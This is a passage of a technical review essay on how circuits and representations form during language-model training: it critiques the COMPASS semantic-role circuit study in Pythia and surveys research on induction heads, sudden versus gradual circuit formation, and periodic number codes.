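Seijo and Sen note that their results extend to other parametric curves on either side of the jump, which would include the straight lines in COMPASS. Their theory assumes independent measurements at random points, whereas successive checkpoints come from one training run and researchers choose which to analyse. The theory also doesn't show whether COMPASS's intervals are too wide or too narrow, but it does make their width a poor measure of how smooth the curves are. Running the same procedure, at the same checkpoints, on a mechanism known to form suddenly would be a more direct check. If induction heads also produced intervals from 8 to 10,000, then wide intervals would not be evidence that a mechanism forms gradually.

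#### The measurement that jumps

The researchers designed the change-point procedure for both the concentration of attribution and faithfulness, but they report change-points only for concentration. A sudden change would be most likely to show up in faithfulness, which crashes and recovers. The results therefore support, at most, a claim about structure, and they can't rule out an abrupt change in what the circuits do.

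The revision moves Instrument's change-point from step 512 to step 50,000 but gives an interval of 128 to 10,000, which doesn't contain the new estimate. An interval built from the middle 95% of bootstrap estimates can exclude the original estimate only if the resamples almost never reproduce it. Either one of the numbers is a mistake, or the estimate depends on a few particular checkpoints.

#### An earlier study with the opposite conclusion

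Six months before the COMPASS paper, the same three researchers had argued in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) that semantic structure does emerge in phase transitions. They trained three small models, with one to three layers, on 25,000 artificial sentences with labelled roles. During training, they tracked the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change, and the intrinsic dimension of the internal vectors, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in.

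In every model, curvature rose and then fell, while dimension rose and levelled off. The researchers dated the phase transition to the point where the two curves crossed, around step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. This is not a very good definition, because curvature and dimension have different units, so rescaling either axis would move the crossing. Slowly changing curves can also cross as easily as quickly changing ones.

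The TRACE and COMPASS studies differ less in their observations than in their conclusions. The TRACE models also learned early to produce words of the right semantic category, while probes detected changes in their internal representations long afterwards. Aljaafari and colleagues called that a phase transition followed by deeper abstraction. The COMPASS paper described early function followed by long structural change as gradual refinement. The two studies used different models, data and measurements, so neither refutes the other.

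### When the model comes to need a circuit

The paper's most surprising dates are for when circuits become indispensable. In the paper's first version, Pythia-1B comes to depend on its Time, Goal and Source circuits at step 0, on its Instrument circuit at step 32 and on its Location circuit at step 128.

A model with random weights can't complete these prompts, so it can't depend on a circuit to complete them. Even at step 128, the model has seen less than 0.1% of its training text. Dates this early would be very strange results from a real ablation test, but the looser rule in the paper's algorithm could easily produce them.

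Evidence from another ability makes the early dates even harder to believe. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested number agreement in the same Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. A model got credit only if it gave "is" the higher probability after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" the higher probability after "The keys to the cabinet". At steps 256 and 512, the models always gave the singular verb the higher probability, and none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B got 99% right.

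The agreement task only requires a choice between two verbs, while COMPASS's prompts require the model to rank the right word above every other token in its vocabulary. A model could in principle learn semantic roles before agreement, but if its choice of verb doesn't depend on whether the subject is singular or plural at step 512, it is unlikely to have had a working circuit for instruments at step 32.

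The thresholds for detecting a circuit show how unreliable faithfulness is at this stage. COMPASS counts a circuit as detectable once its faithfulness clearly exceeds the level at the first few checkpoints. The thresholds for Goal, Source and Topic were 1.02, 1.22 and 1.17, so each circuit alone would have to do better than the whole model to count as detectable.

Aljaafari and colleagues also claim, in several places, that circuits consolidate structurally before they become indispensable to the model. Most of their own dates for Pythia-1B go against this. In the first version of the paper, six roles have dates for both events, and only Instrument and Location follow the claimed order. Time, Goal, Source and Topic became indispensable before they consolidated. In the revision, Instrument also became indispensable before it consolidated.

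### Tables and versions that disagree

The appendix reports larger gaps in the stated order for Pythia-14M. For example, the Time circuit consolidated at step 512 but didn't become indispensable until step 71,000. These results are less persuasive because it is unclear which model they came from. The first version gives the following figures for the final circuits of the two smaller models.

| Role | 14M: share of top 20 | 14M: nodes needed for 95% | 410M: share of top 20 | 410M: nodes needed for 95% |
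|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | 98.8% | 15 | 90.6% | 23 |
| Instrument | 83.3% | 17 | 83.3% | 28 |
| Location | 84.1% | 17 | 84.1% | 27 |
| Time | 97.4% | 17 | 97.4% | 20 |

The paper's figures for Instrument in Pythia-14M contradict each other. They put 95% of the mass in 17 nodes but only 83% in the top 20. The figures for Location have the same problem. Both top-20 shares are identical to those for Pythia-410M, where they fit the node counts, so someone probably copied them into the wrong column. The figures for Time also conflict, though less obviously, since its top ten nodes hold 62.8% of the mass in one table and 80% in another. The revision still contains the contradiction for Instrument.

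The copying may go beyond one table. In the appendix's text on Pythia-14M, the range for the top 20 is 0.83–0.97, 20–28 nodes cover 95%, and Time is the most concentrated role, with 95% in 20 nodes. These details match Pythia-410M in the table above, not Pythia-14M. The dates in the same passage might therefore also belong to Pythia-410M, but readers can't check this from the paper.

#### The Time circuit

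The Time circuit changed more than any other between versions of the paper. In the November 2025 version, the final Time circuit in Pythia-1B had 16 nodes and no attention heads. Aljaafari and colleagues explained that the model could recognise expressions of time with MLPs alone because they form a small, regular set. In the January 2026 version, the circuit had 22 nodes and seven heads, spread from layer 3 to layer 15, and they described Time and Beneficiary as the two most complex circuits. A caption in that version still describes the Time circuit as gradually eliminating attention.

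The first result should have looked suspicious, because a circuit without attention can use only the last token of the prompt. If the prompt ends in "the", the circuit has no information about the preposition that came before, so it can't distinguish one role from another. The diagrams leave out weaker edges, so the full circuit may have included some attention, in which case "completely attention-free" was true only of the diagrams.

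The researchers had a plausible semantic reason for Time being the simplest role, but six weeks later they placed it among the most complex. This reversal shows how easily an explanation can be fitted to a circuit diagram. It also matters for the argument about training, because the loss of attention heads in Time was one of the clearest examples of a circuit being pruned.

The headline figures changed much less. The range for the top 20 nodes went from 89–94% to 89–92%, and the range for overlap between models went from 24–59% to 24–51%. Both versions' abstracts give the first range for 28 nodes, but in the tables it applies to the top 20. The first abstract says that larger models sometimes bypass localised circuits. The abstract published in July 2026 omits this and says that larger models reuse similar components and rewire the connections.

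### Wording and word frequency

The paraphrase test is one of two controls for the possibility that the circuits respond to particular phrases rather than to roles. The original circuits kept most of their faithfulness when "using the" replaced "with the". But the test covers only Instrument and Location, and only at the final checkpoint, so it doesn't show how the circuits developed. A circuit could begin by responding to one exact phrase and generalise later, which would be a form of refinement. Repeating the test at each checkpoint would show whether this happens.

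The second control tests whether common phrases produce different circuits from rare ones. Aljaafari and colleagues sampled 5,000 documents, about 50 million tokens, from Pythia's training text and counted the phrases that mark each role. Location and Time were the most common, at about 5,500 occurrences per million tokens. Instrument had about 2,000, Beneficiary 1,500 and Topic 500. None of the correlations between these counts and the properties of the final circuits was statistically significant. The strongest correlation, 0.43, was with the measure of how unequally the mass is spread across the nodes.

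With only eight roles, this test had little chance of detecting a relationship, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The observed correlation was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9, which is compatible with either no relationship or a very strong one. A similar test of whether the number of prompts per role affected the circuits has the same weakness.

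Aljaafari and colleagues also point to Location and Time, which are almost equally frequent but have different circuits in the revision. The Location circuit has 20 nodes and four heads, and the Time circuit has 22 nodes and seven heads. They conclude that a role's circuit reflects the processing the role requires, not how often it occurs. But the two roles differ by three heads, while the two published accounts of the Time circuit differ by seven.

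More importantly, the control measures how often "with the" occurs, when it should measure how often a tool follows "with the". A model could learn to associate the phrase with tools equally well whether the phrase is common or rare, and it would pass both controls.

### What survives

Some of the study holds up. Attribution in the final circuits is clearly more concentrated than an even spread, and no structural measurement shows an obvious break late in training. The circuits may also have kept changing. In the first version's diagrams, the Topic circuit lost a first-layer head by the midpoint of training and regained it by the end, while the Source circuit gained a head in layer 3 only after the midpoint. Each circuit was extracted only once at each of three checkpoints, so some of these changes could come from the discovery method.

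Yao and colleagues found better evidence that circuits keep changing by studying number agreement, where they tested each component by intervening on it. They checked whether the model's preference for the right verb disappeared when they replaced the component's output with an average, and whether it reversed when they swapped in the output from the sentence with the other subject. Then they looked for the smallest set of MLP neurons at the subject that had at least half the possible effect in both tests.

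In Pythia-1B this took about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 20 were still in the set at step 50,000 and 18 at the end of training. The attention heads changed more. Two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's grammatical number early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. None of the ten Pythia-410M runs had the same three leading heads at the end as at step 2,000.

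All this happened while Pythia-1B's accuracy stayed high, at 99% at step 2,000 and 95% at the end of training. The ability had appeared between steps 512 and 2,000, about 1% of the run. The mechanism for agreement therefore formed quickly and then reorganised over a long period. A study that measured only one of these changes would have supported either the sudden or the gradual account, but not both.

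The COMPASS results give some evidence that semantic-role circuits reorganised over a long period, but almost none about how the model acquired the ability to handle roles. The published curves show how the circuits' structure and faithfulness changed, but not how often the full model completed the prompts correctly at each checkpoint. Plotting that accuracy, with enough checkpoints between steps 500 and 5,000, would be the simplest way to find out whether the model also learned to handle roles quickly.

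## Circuits that form suddenly

Each training step changes a model's weights only slightly, so it isn't obvious how a mechanism could appear suddenly. One explanation is that some mechanisms have several parts that are of little use until all of them work. Most of the evidence comes from the induction head, which forms in Pythia models at about the same time as number agreement.

### Why half the circuit earns almost nothing

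Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Call the tokens A B … A. To predict B, the model uses two attention heads in different layers:

1. At B, a head in an earlier layer copies in the identity of the token before it. The vector at that position now records both "Dursley" and "Mrs came before".
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer looks for a position marked "Mrs came before", and finds B.
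3. The later head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

Strictly speaking, only the later head is called the induction head, but it relies on the marks left by the earlier one. Without them, it could still find the first A, which matches the current token, but copying from there would promote "Mrs" instead of "Dursley". The marks also don't help find B unless the later head uses them.

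A simplified calculation shows how this can delay learning. Suppose the marking has strength a and the search has strength b, each between 0 and 1, and together they lower the loss by ab. Gradient descent then increases a at rate b, and b at rate a. If both start at 0.01, both grow as 0.01 × e^t.

| Time | Strength of each part | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 2.3 | 0.1 | 1% |
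| 3.9 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 4.6 | 1 | 100% |

With two parts and a benefit of ab, half the time passes before the model gets 1% of the benefit. With three parts and a benefit of abc, the change is much sharper, because the parts take 90 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 and only nine more to reach 1. If each part were useful alone, so that the benefit was (a + b)/2, both would grow at a constant rate and the benefit would rise in a straight line.

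This calculation leaves out that knowing the previous token also helps real models make other predictions. After "York", for example, "City" is more likely if the token before was "New". The marking head can therefore form first because it helps with such predictions, and the model then has only the search left to learn.

### The discovery of 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They tested every attention head on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help. An induction head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise the model's score for that token. In models with at least two layers, such heads appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which for the large models was about 1–2% of the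 way through training.

In-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, improved sharply in the same window. The researchers measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the window and about 0.4 nats from then on. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window, where it fell more steeply than before or after.

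The researchers checked which predictions had changed in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. The model got better at finishing the repeated name "The Dursleys". It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect this mistake from a model that had just learned to copy.

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't normally form the circuit, because the second head needs the first one's output. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current token's key, where a key is the vector that later tokens match against:

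new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1),

with s a learned number between 0 and 1. This supplies the marking step almost for free. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This is good evidence for the missing-part explanation. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning.

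The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each and no ablations at full scale. They also suggest that models may learn a general ability to combine heads across layers in this window, which would make induction heads one result among several. In their own models, unlike in Pythia, no scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the window, so they ruled out that cause.

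### Attention that follows grammar

A second example, involving grammar, comes from a 2024 study that *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes. Chen and co-authors studied BERT, which fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and found attention patterns that suddenly came to follow grammatical dependencies. In "The courier delivered the package", for example, an attention head that follows dependencies links "courier" and "package" to "delivered", the verb they depend on. Performance on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical knowledge, improved abruptly afterwards.

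Aoyama and Wilcox found the same order of events in Pythia and in their own GPT-2-style models. For each type of dependency, they picked the best attention head and counted the words whose strongest attention link was with the word they depend on. This score rose suddenly, and BLiMP results improved afterward.

Aoyama and Wilcox mainly studied how well models predict human reading times. In three of the four reading datasets, the models' fit peaked close to the transition, then stopped improving or got worse. Ablating the specialised heads gave mixed results, so they attribute the decline to how training continues after the transition rather than to the heads.

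In ordinary training, a model at a later step has also seen more text, so a sudden change could depend on the amount of data as well as on the optimiser. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and keeping the best checkpoint from each run. Dependency-following attention appeared sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. Results from five runs varied most near the threshold, as happens near many phase transitions in physics.

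Catteau and colleagues then analysed a simpler model that they could solve mathematically. Its two heads must find one informative token among several noisy ones. Part of the signal is the same in every example, and two identical heads can learn it. The other part flips its sign at random, and the heads can use it only if each specialises in one sign. The heads begin to separate when the dataset grows past a critical size, and the error curve has a kink at that point. The separation starts at zero and grows continuously, so a phase transition in the physicist's sense need not involve a jump.

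Their analysis also shows that when the penalty on large weights is weak, the heads can differentiate just by fitting noise in the training data, which doesn't help on new examples. A new attention pattern is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless behaviour improves too.

### What sets the date

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads appear. They trained GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes B (sequences per update) and context lengths C (tokens per sequence). The number of updates before induction heads began to form was roughly

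U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it gives about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. With a larger batch, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens depends partly on the settings they used.

Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and two further seeds for six of the settings gave similar times. But the number of tokens per update ranged from 500 to 2 million, and a correlation over such a wide range can be high even when individual predictions are well off. For Pythia, which was trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about step 390, whereas *Which Attention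 Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads emerge at around step 1,000. Some of this gap is due to definitions, because the formula predicts when the rise starts.

When Aoyama and colleagues selected text with fewer repeated word pairs, induction scores rose more slowly, but the point in training when they began to rise didn't change significantly. The correlation with that starting point was −0.64, and there were few settings to compare, so they could have missed a real effect. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the passages contained natural repetitions, or when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter.

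The formula fits less well with results from OLMo, another family of open models. Aoyama and colleagues didn't use OLMo because its first checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, and they expected induction heads to have formed by then. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates the induction circuit to 23 billion tokens in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and to 20 billion in the related OLMoE. The formula gives roughly 1 billion for updates of a few million tokens. Xu used a different threshold and the models had different training data, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

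Xu also found a separate change in attention, long after the induction circuit had formed. Attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token, became common at 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE.

*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) describes the growth of induction heads in small models as gradual. The study counts induction heads and averages their scores, but both figures would also rise gradually if each head formed suddenly at a different time.

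### Random steps and sparse attention patterns

The dates in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments barely changed with the seed. For specific abilities, the seed can matter a great deal. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. They had four tasks, with one prompt for each:

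- repeating a string of tokens;
- completing "atten-" with "tion" when the word has occurred before;
- continuing a numbered list;
- working out that John gave the drink to Mary.

They dated an ability to the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's top prediction. On the string task, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some runs of smaller models never did. The date varied widely even among runs of the same model size. The probability of the right token typically stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

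To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took each head's attention pattern from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted it into the one just before. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. Inserting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the jump, so the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the rest of the computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the rest much earlier.

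The jumps also came at different times when the researchers used different prompts for the string task. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top 16 heads for two prompts had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.05 by chance. Different prompts therefore share some of the mechanism, but most of their top heads differ.

Baherwani and colleagues call the patterns sparse because a head must attend to a few positions out of many. They studied how hard these patterns are to find, using an artificial task with 16 random bits followed by 16 answers. Each answer indicated whether a fixed set of three input bits contained an odd number of ones. This is an extreme case of a circuit whose parts are useless alone, since knowing two of the three bits doesn't help when the third can always reverse the answer.

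A one-layer transformer learned this task in jumps. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned which bits to attend to for another answer. The order and timing of the drops depended on the seed. When the researchers added a bias that directed attention to the right bits, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately, so learning where to attend had taken nearly all the training time.

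Longer inputs made the search much harder. With 32 bits, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on a single bit or on all of them. In another task, each cell in a row depended only on its neighbours in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the attention bias, the flat period lasted only about 100 steps.

### Predicting the date from inside the model

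If the date varies from run to run, researchers may still be able to predict it by watching the particular run. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, did this for induction heads, using a theory borrowed from the physics of nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to form when enough molecules happen to line up. Dong proposes that a circuit forms at the rate

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D.

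Here N is the number of places in the model where the circuit could form, ν is how often training produces a new arrangement, and σ(c) grows with the concentration c of useful examples in the data. K is the number of parts that must come together, β is the penalty per part, and D is the rate at which training destroys what has formed.

For an induction head, K is 2, and the first part to appear is the head that attends to the previous token. The theory implies that the full circuit should form at e^(β(K−1)) times the training step at which that first head appears. Dong measured this multiple as 1.241 in five Pythia models and then kept it fixed. If the previous-token head reached its threshold at step 800, the induction head should follow at about step 993.

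Dong then predicted the dates for six other Pythia models. The median error was 5%, and all six predictions fell within the 25% margin set in advance. A separate test gave a multiple of 1.244 for OLMo-1B. Predictions based on randomly chosen heads had an error of 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for those based on the previous-token head.

The 25% margin is too wide to be much of a test. If the true multiple is about 1.24, predicting that both heads form at the same time gives an error of about 19%, which is within the margin. The 5% figure is more impressive, but it relies on interpolation, because a gap of 24% is much smaller than the spacing between Pythia's checkpoints at this stage. Five of the six models were Pythia variants trained on data with duplicates removed, so they were similar to the models that Dong used to set the multiple.

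The theory itself rests on three assumptions:

- Training explores arrangements randomly enough for the mathematics of rare events to apply. Dong notes that nobody has proved this for transformers.
- The parts must come together at the same time, with no credit for partial progress.
- The parts fall into place independently of one another.

The second assumption holds exactly in one of Dong's artificial tasks, where each extra part made the wait at least 11 times as long. In Pythia, the second part of the induction circuit adds only 24% to the wait. This small increase suggests that the model reaches the full circuit mostly because the previous-token head guides it there, with little need for a rare coincidence.

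Dong tested for partial credit in real models by ablating single heads from Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Across 32 combinations of model, checkpoint and ability, removing one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the ability. According to Dong, partial credit would have left 50–83%. But Dong counted a head as a part only if the model needed it individually, so a large loss was almost guaranteed. Dong also withdrew some results from another artificial task after finding that networks used a two-part shortcut to solve versions meant to need three or more parts.

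Dong's experiments on training data are more convincing. Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on text mixed with repeated passages. Induction heads formed in none of the 12 runs where the share of repeated passages was 26% or less, but in four of the five runs at 28%. Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads need a minimum amount of repetition.

#### Is the timing unpredictable?

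Dong presents the predictions as a direct counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues and to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which calls the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable". The three papers contradict one another less than Dong suggests.

Lavie and colleagues studied a single attention head that had to output the token before each position. With little training data, the head spread its attention evenly over the sequence. At around 300 training sequences, it jumped to the correct pattern, and the loss dropped with no earlier sign of the change. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that turns scores into attention weights, the correct pattern developed gradually. The softmax can therefore affect how suddenly a circuit forms.

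The head in their study is the first part of the induction circuit, which Dong uses as the warning sign. Dong's method predicts the second part once the first is visible, so it doesn't show that the first is predictable. Lavie and colleagues also derived how much data the jump requires. For long sequences of length L, the amount grows in proportion to L × (ln L)², and the full formula matched their experiments closely. They use "unpredictable" to mean that the network shows no sign of the jump in advance, even though theory can be used to estimate roughly where it will come.

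Baherwani and colleagues showed that the time at which a circuit forms varies between seeds. A warning sign measured within a run could vary in the same way and still predict when the circuit will form. Dong's advance predictions cover only induction, so nobody has yet tested this on the list or John-and-Mary tasks of Baherwani and colleagues.

### Copying, grammar and meaning

None of these circuits is clearly semantic. Induction heads work on random tokens, so they don't depend on meaning. Dependency-following heads track grammatical form, although the link between a verb and its object helps show who did what. Mary is the recipient of the drink, but a model can find her name by choosing the one that has occurred only once.

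Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also match tokens that are similar but not identical, which could involve meaning. If a text contains "the doctor was late", for example, such a head might help to predict "late" after "the physician was". But they used exact copying to identify induction heads and to date their appearance, so the sudden start of copying is weak evidence of when matching by meaning begins.

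Semantic roles also differ from induction in that learning only part of the pattern helps a model more. Expecting a tool after "with the" already improves the model's predictions, and each further clue, such as the verb, can improve them a little more. If the missing-part explanation is right, role circuits should form less suddenly than induction heads.

Function-vector heads are more closely tied to meaning than induction heads, because they help a model work out which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares the two types in seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 and then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise only at around step 16,000 and rose gradually until the end of training. The study used eight checkpoints per model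 and averaged scores over the top 2% of heads, so the gradual rise could contain short jumps in individual heads.

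## Circuits and representations that form slowly

Some mechanisms form suddenly because their parts are of little use until all of them work. If the parts already exist, connecting them helps from the start, so the mechanism can form gradually. Suppose a model has two working parts, each useful for something else, and lacks only the connection between them. If the connection has strength c, between 0 and 1, and lowers the loss by g × c, gradient descent increases c at the constant rate g, and the connection is complete at time 1/g.

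When g is 1, this takes one unit of time, but when g is 0.01, it takes 100. In the same kind of simplified model, two missing parts worth 1 in total took 4.6 units to form. Connecting old parts can therefore take much longer than building new ones if the connection isn't worth much. Real optimisers rescale their updates, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

A mechanism also grows steadily when it consists of many pieces that each help a little on their own, as number representations seem to. In contrast, the clearest example of existing parts combining late comes from a small model that had learned some German.

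### A German detector and German word sequences

Neuron 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model activates on German text. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found that it works together with later neurons that detect common German word sequences and raise the score of the right continuation. After "zum Bei", for instance, the next token is very likely "spiel", because "zum Beispiel" is German for "for example". In the finished model, the later neurons raise the score only if the German neuron is active. The researchers call this a contextual n-gram circuit.

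To find the neuron, the researchers trained a probe on each neuron's activations for German and English text from the European Parliament. They then ablated it by fixing its activation at its average on English text, so that later layers no longer received its signal that the text was German. This could do damage in two ways, because the neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens and also affects what later layers do. To isolate the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but held the later layers' outputs at their values from a normal run. For a set of 189 trigrams (sequences of three tokens), most of the damage came through the later layers.

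The paper dates events by checkpoint number, which corresponds to the steps below if the numbering starts at 0. F1 measures how well the neuron separates German from English, and a perfect score is 1.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 512 | The model learned almost all the trigrams, and the German neuron mostly formed |
| 3,000 | The neuron reached an F1 of 0.90 |
| 10,000 | Ablating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% |
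| 20,000 | Its F1 reached 0.97, but until then ablating it had hardly affected the trigrams |
| 90,000 | Ablating it raised the loss on German text by over 10% |

By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. Both parts had formed early, but the model learned to use them together only over the rest of training. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning one made of components that already exist.

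The researchers selected trigrams that depended heavily on the neuron, so the result doesn't apply to German word sequences in general. But the slow growth doesn't seem to be just an average over many sudden changes. They plotted the median across the trigrams. If each trigram had switched from no dependence to full dependence at its own time, the median would have stayed almost flat until about half had switched.

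It is less clear why the circuit forms at all, because the model's loss on the trigrams had nearly levelled off before it began to depend on the neuron. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the circuit reduces interference. Models store more features than they have neurons, so a detector for a German sequence may respond weakly to unrelated text. Requiring the German neuron to be active would prevent this. If they are right, most of the benefit would be on text that isn't German, which the trigram loss doesn't measure.

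#### The early rapid phase

Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them formed early, around step 512. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss, and the model had unlearned the majority by about step 5,000. It is still unexplained why the model learned so many detectors that it barely used.

This rapid phase came while the learning rate was still rising in warm-up, which may partly explain it. Warm-up can't explain all sudden learning, since Olsson and colleagues ruled out the learning-rate schedule as the cause for induction heads, but it could still affect the timing. In a study by He and colleagues, 31-million-parameter models differed only in the learning rate of the readout, which was a quarter of the normal rate, normal, or four times normal. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier, with little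 effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, and the result is only indirect evidence about the German detectors because they studied the readout rather than neurons.

### New heads, same algorithm

A circuit can also keep changing after it forms, as some of its components stop doing their job and others take over. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four tasks over 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Two were the John-and-Mary task and subject–verb agreement. In the other two, the correct completion was "he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", or any year later than 1732 after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

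The abilities appeared after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. The ability to choose a later year appeared immediately after induction heads formed. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the John-and-Mary task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the model gained that ability or just before. In Pythia, that is roughly steps 950 to 3,800, or 0.7–2.7% of the run. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the John-and-Mary task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at a pace closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

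The circuits formed fairly quickly, but individual heads went on changing. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 took it on more strongly. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

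To find out whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model solves the John-and-Mary task:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer the name-movers' attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

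They scored each step of the circuit by ablating the heads responsible for it, then dividing the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same point. If ablating the S-inhibition heads had an effect of 3 units and ablating everything had an effect of 5, the heads' score would be 60%. Once the circuit had formed, scores were generally above 50%, and those for name-mover and copy-suppression heads were above 70%. The scores didn't change dramatically when individual heads did.

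This is good evidence that the model used much the same method throughout, though the test somewhat favoured that conclusion. The researchers took the method from the end of training and searched each checkpoint for heads that fitted it, starting only once every type of head had appeared. The scores were between 50% and 70%, so other processes may also have been involved, and those may have changed.

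Head 6 stopped copying names suddenly, but if many heads are replaced at different times, the circuit as a whole changes gradually over most of the run. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) similarly reports that a model's behaviour settles while its neurons keep changing.

A model may depend much less on a circuit after its training data changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed the John-and-Mary circuit in OLMo-2-1B, selecting it from the top 30% of the model's 272 components. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, the circuit scored 50–70% on a measure of how much the model needs it. After a short final stage with a different mix of data, the score fell to 9–13%. In the same stage, accuracy on addition jumped from 2% to 37%, probably because the new data resembled the test tasks more closely. Changing the data can therefore cause a sudden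 jump at the end of an otherwise steady process.

### A periodic code for numbers

The third slow case is a representation rather than a circuit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that models use to represent the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token. In many models, part of the vector repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A part that repeats every 10 numbers is the same for 17, 27 and 37, so it can represent the last digit. A part that repeats every 2 can represent whether a number is odd or even.

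The researchers measured this in two ways. The first is Fourier power, which is large when the vectors vary strongly with a particular period. If e(n) is the vector for the number n, and N is 1,000, then the power at period T is

Φ_T = ‖F_1‖² + … + ‖F_(T−1)‖², with F_k = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × exp(−2πi × kn/T),

where the sum runs over all N numbers. The second is a linear probe that predicts the remainder after dividing n by T. Fu and colleagues adjust its accuracy for guessing:

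κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

For the last digit, guessing gives 10% accuracy and a κ of 0, and an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 50%.

Both measures are necessary because a linear probe may be unable to read the last digit even when the periodic signal is strong. Suppose each number has a single coordinate, A times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits, so that 47 is at 7A + 4B. The power at period 10 depends only on A. If B is tiny, all the numbers ending in 7 are close to 7A, and a probe can pick them out. If B is more than nine times A, the numbers are in their usual order, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear probe can divide this line into at most ten stretches, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%, although the power is the same.

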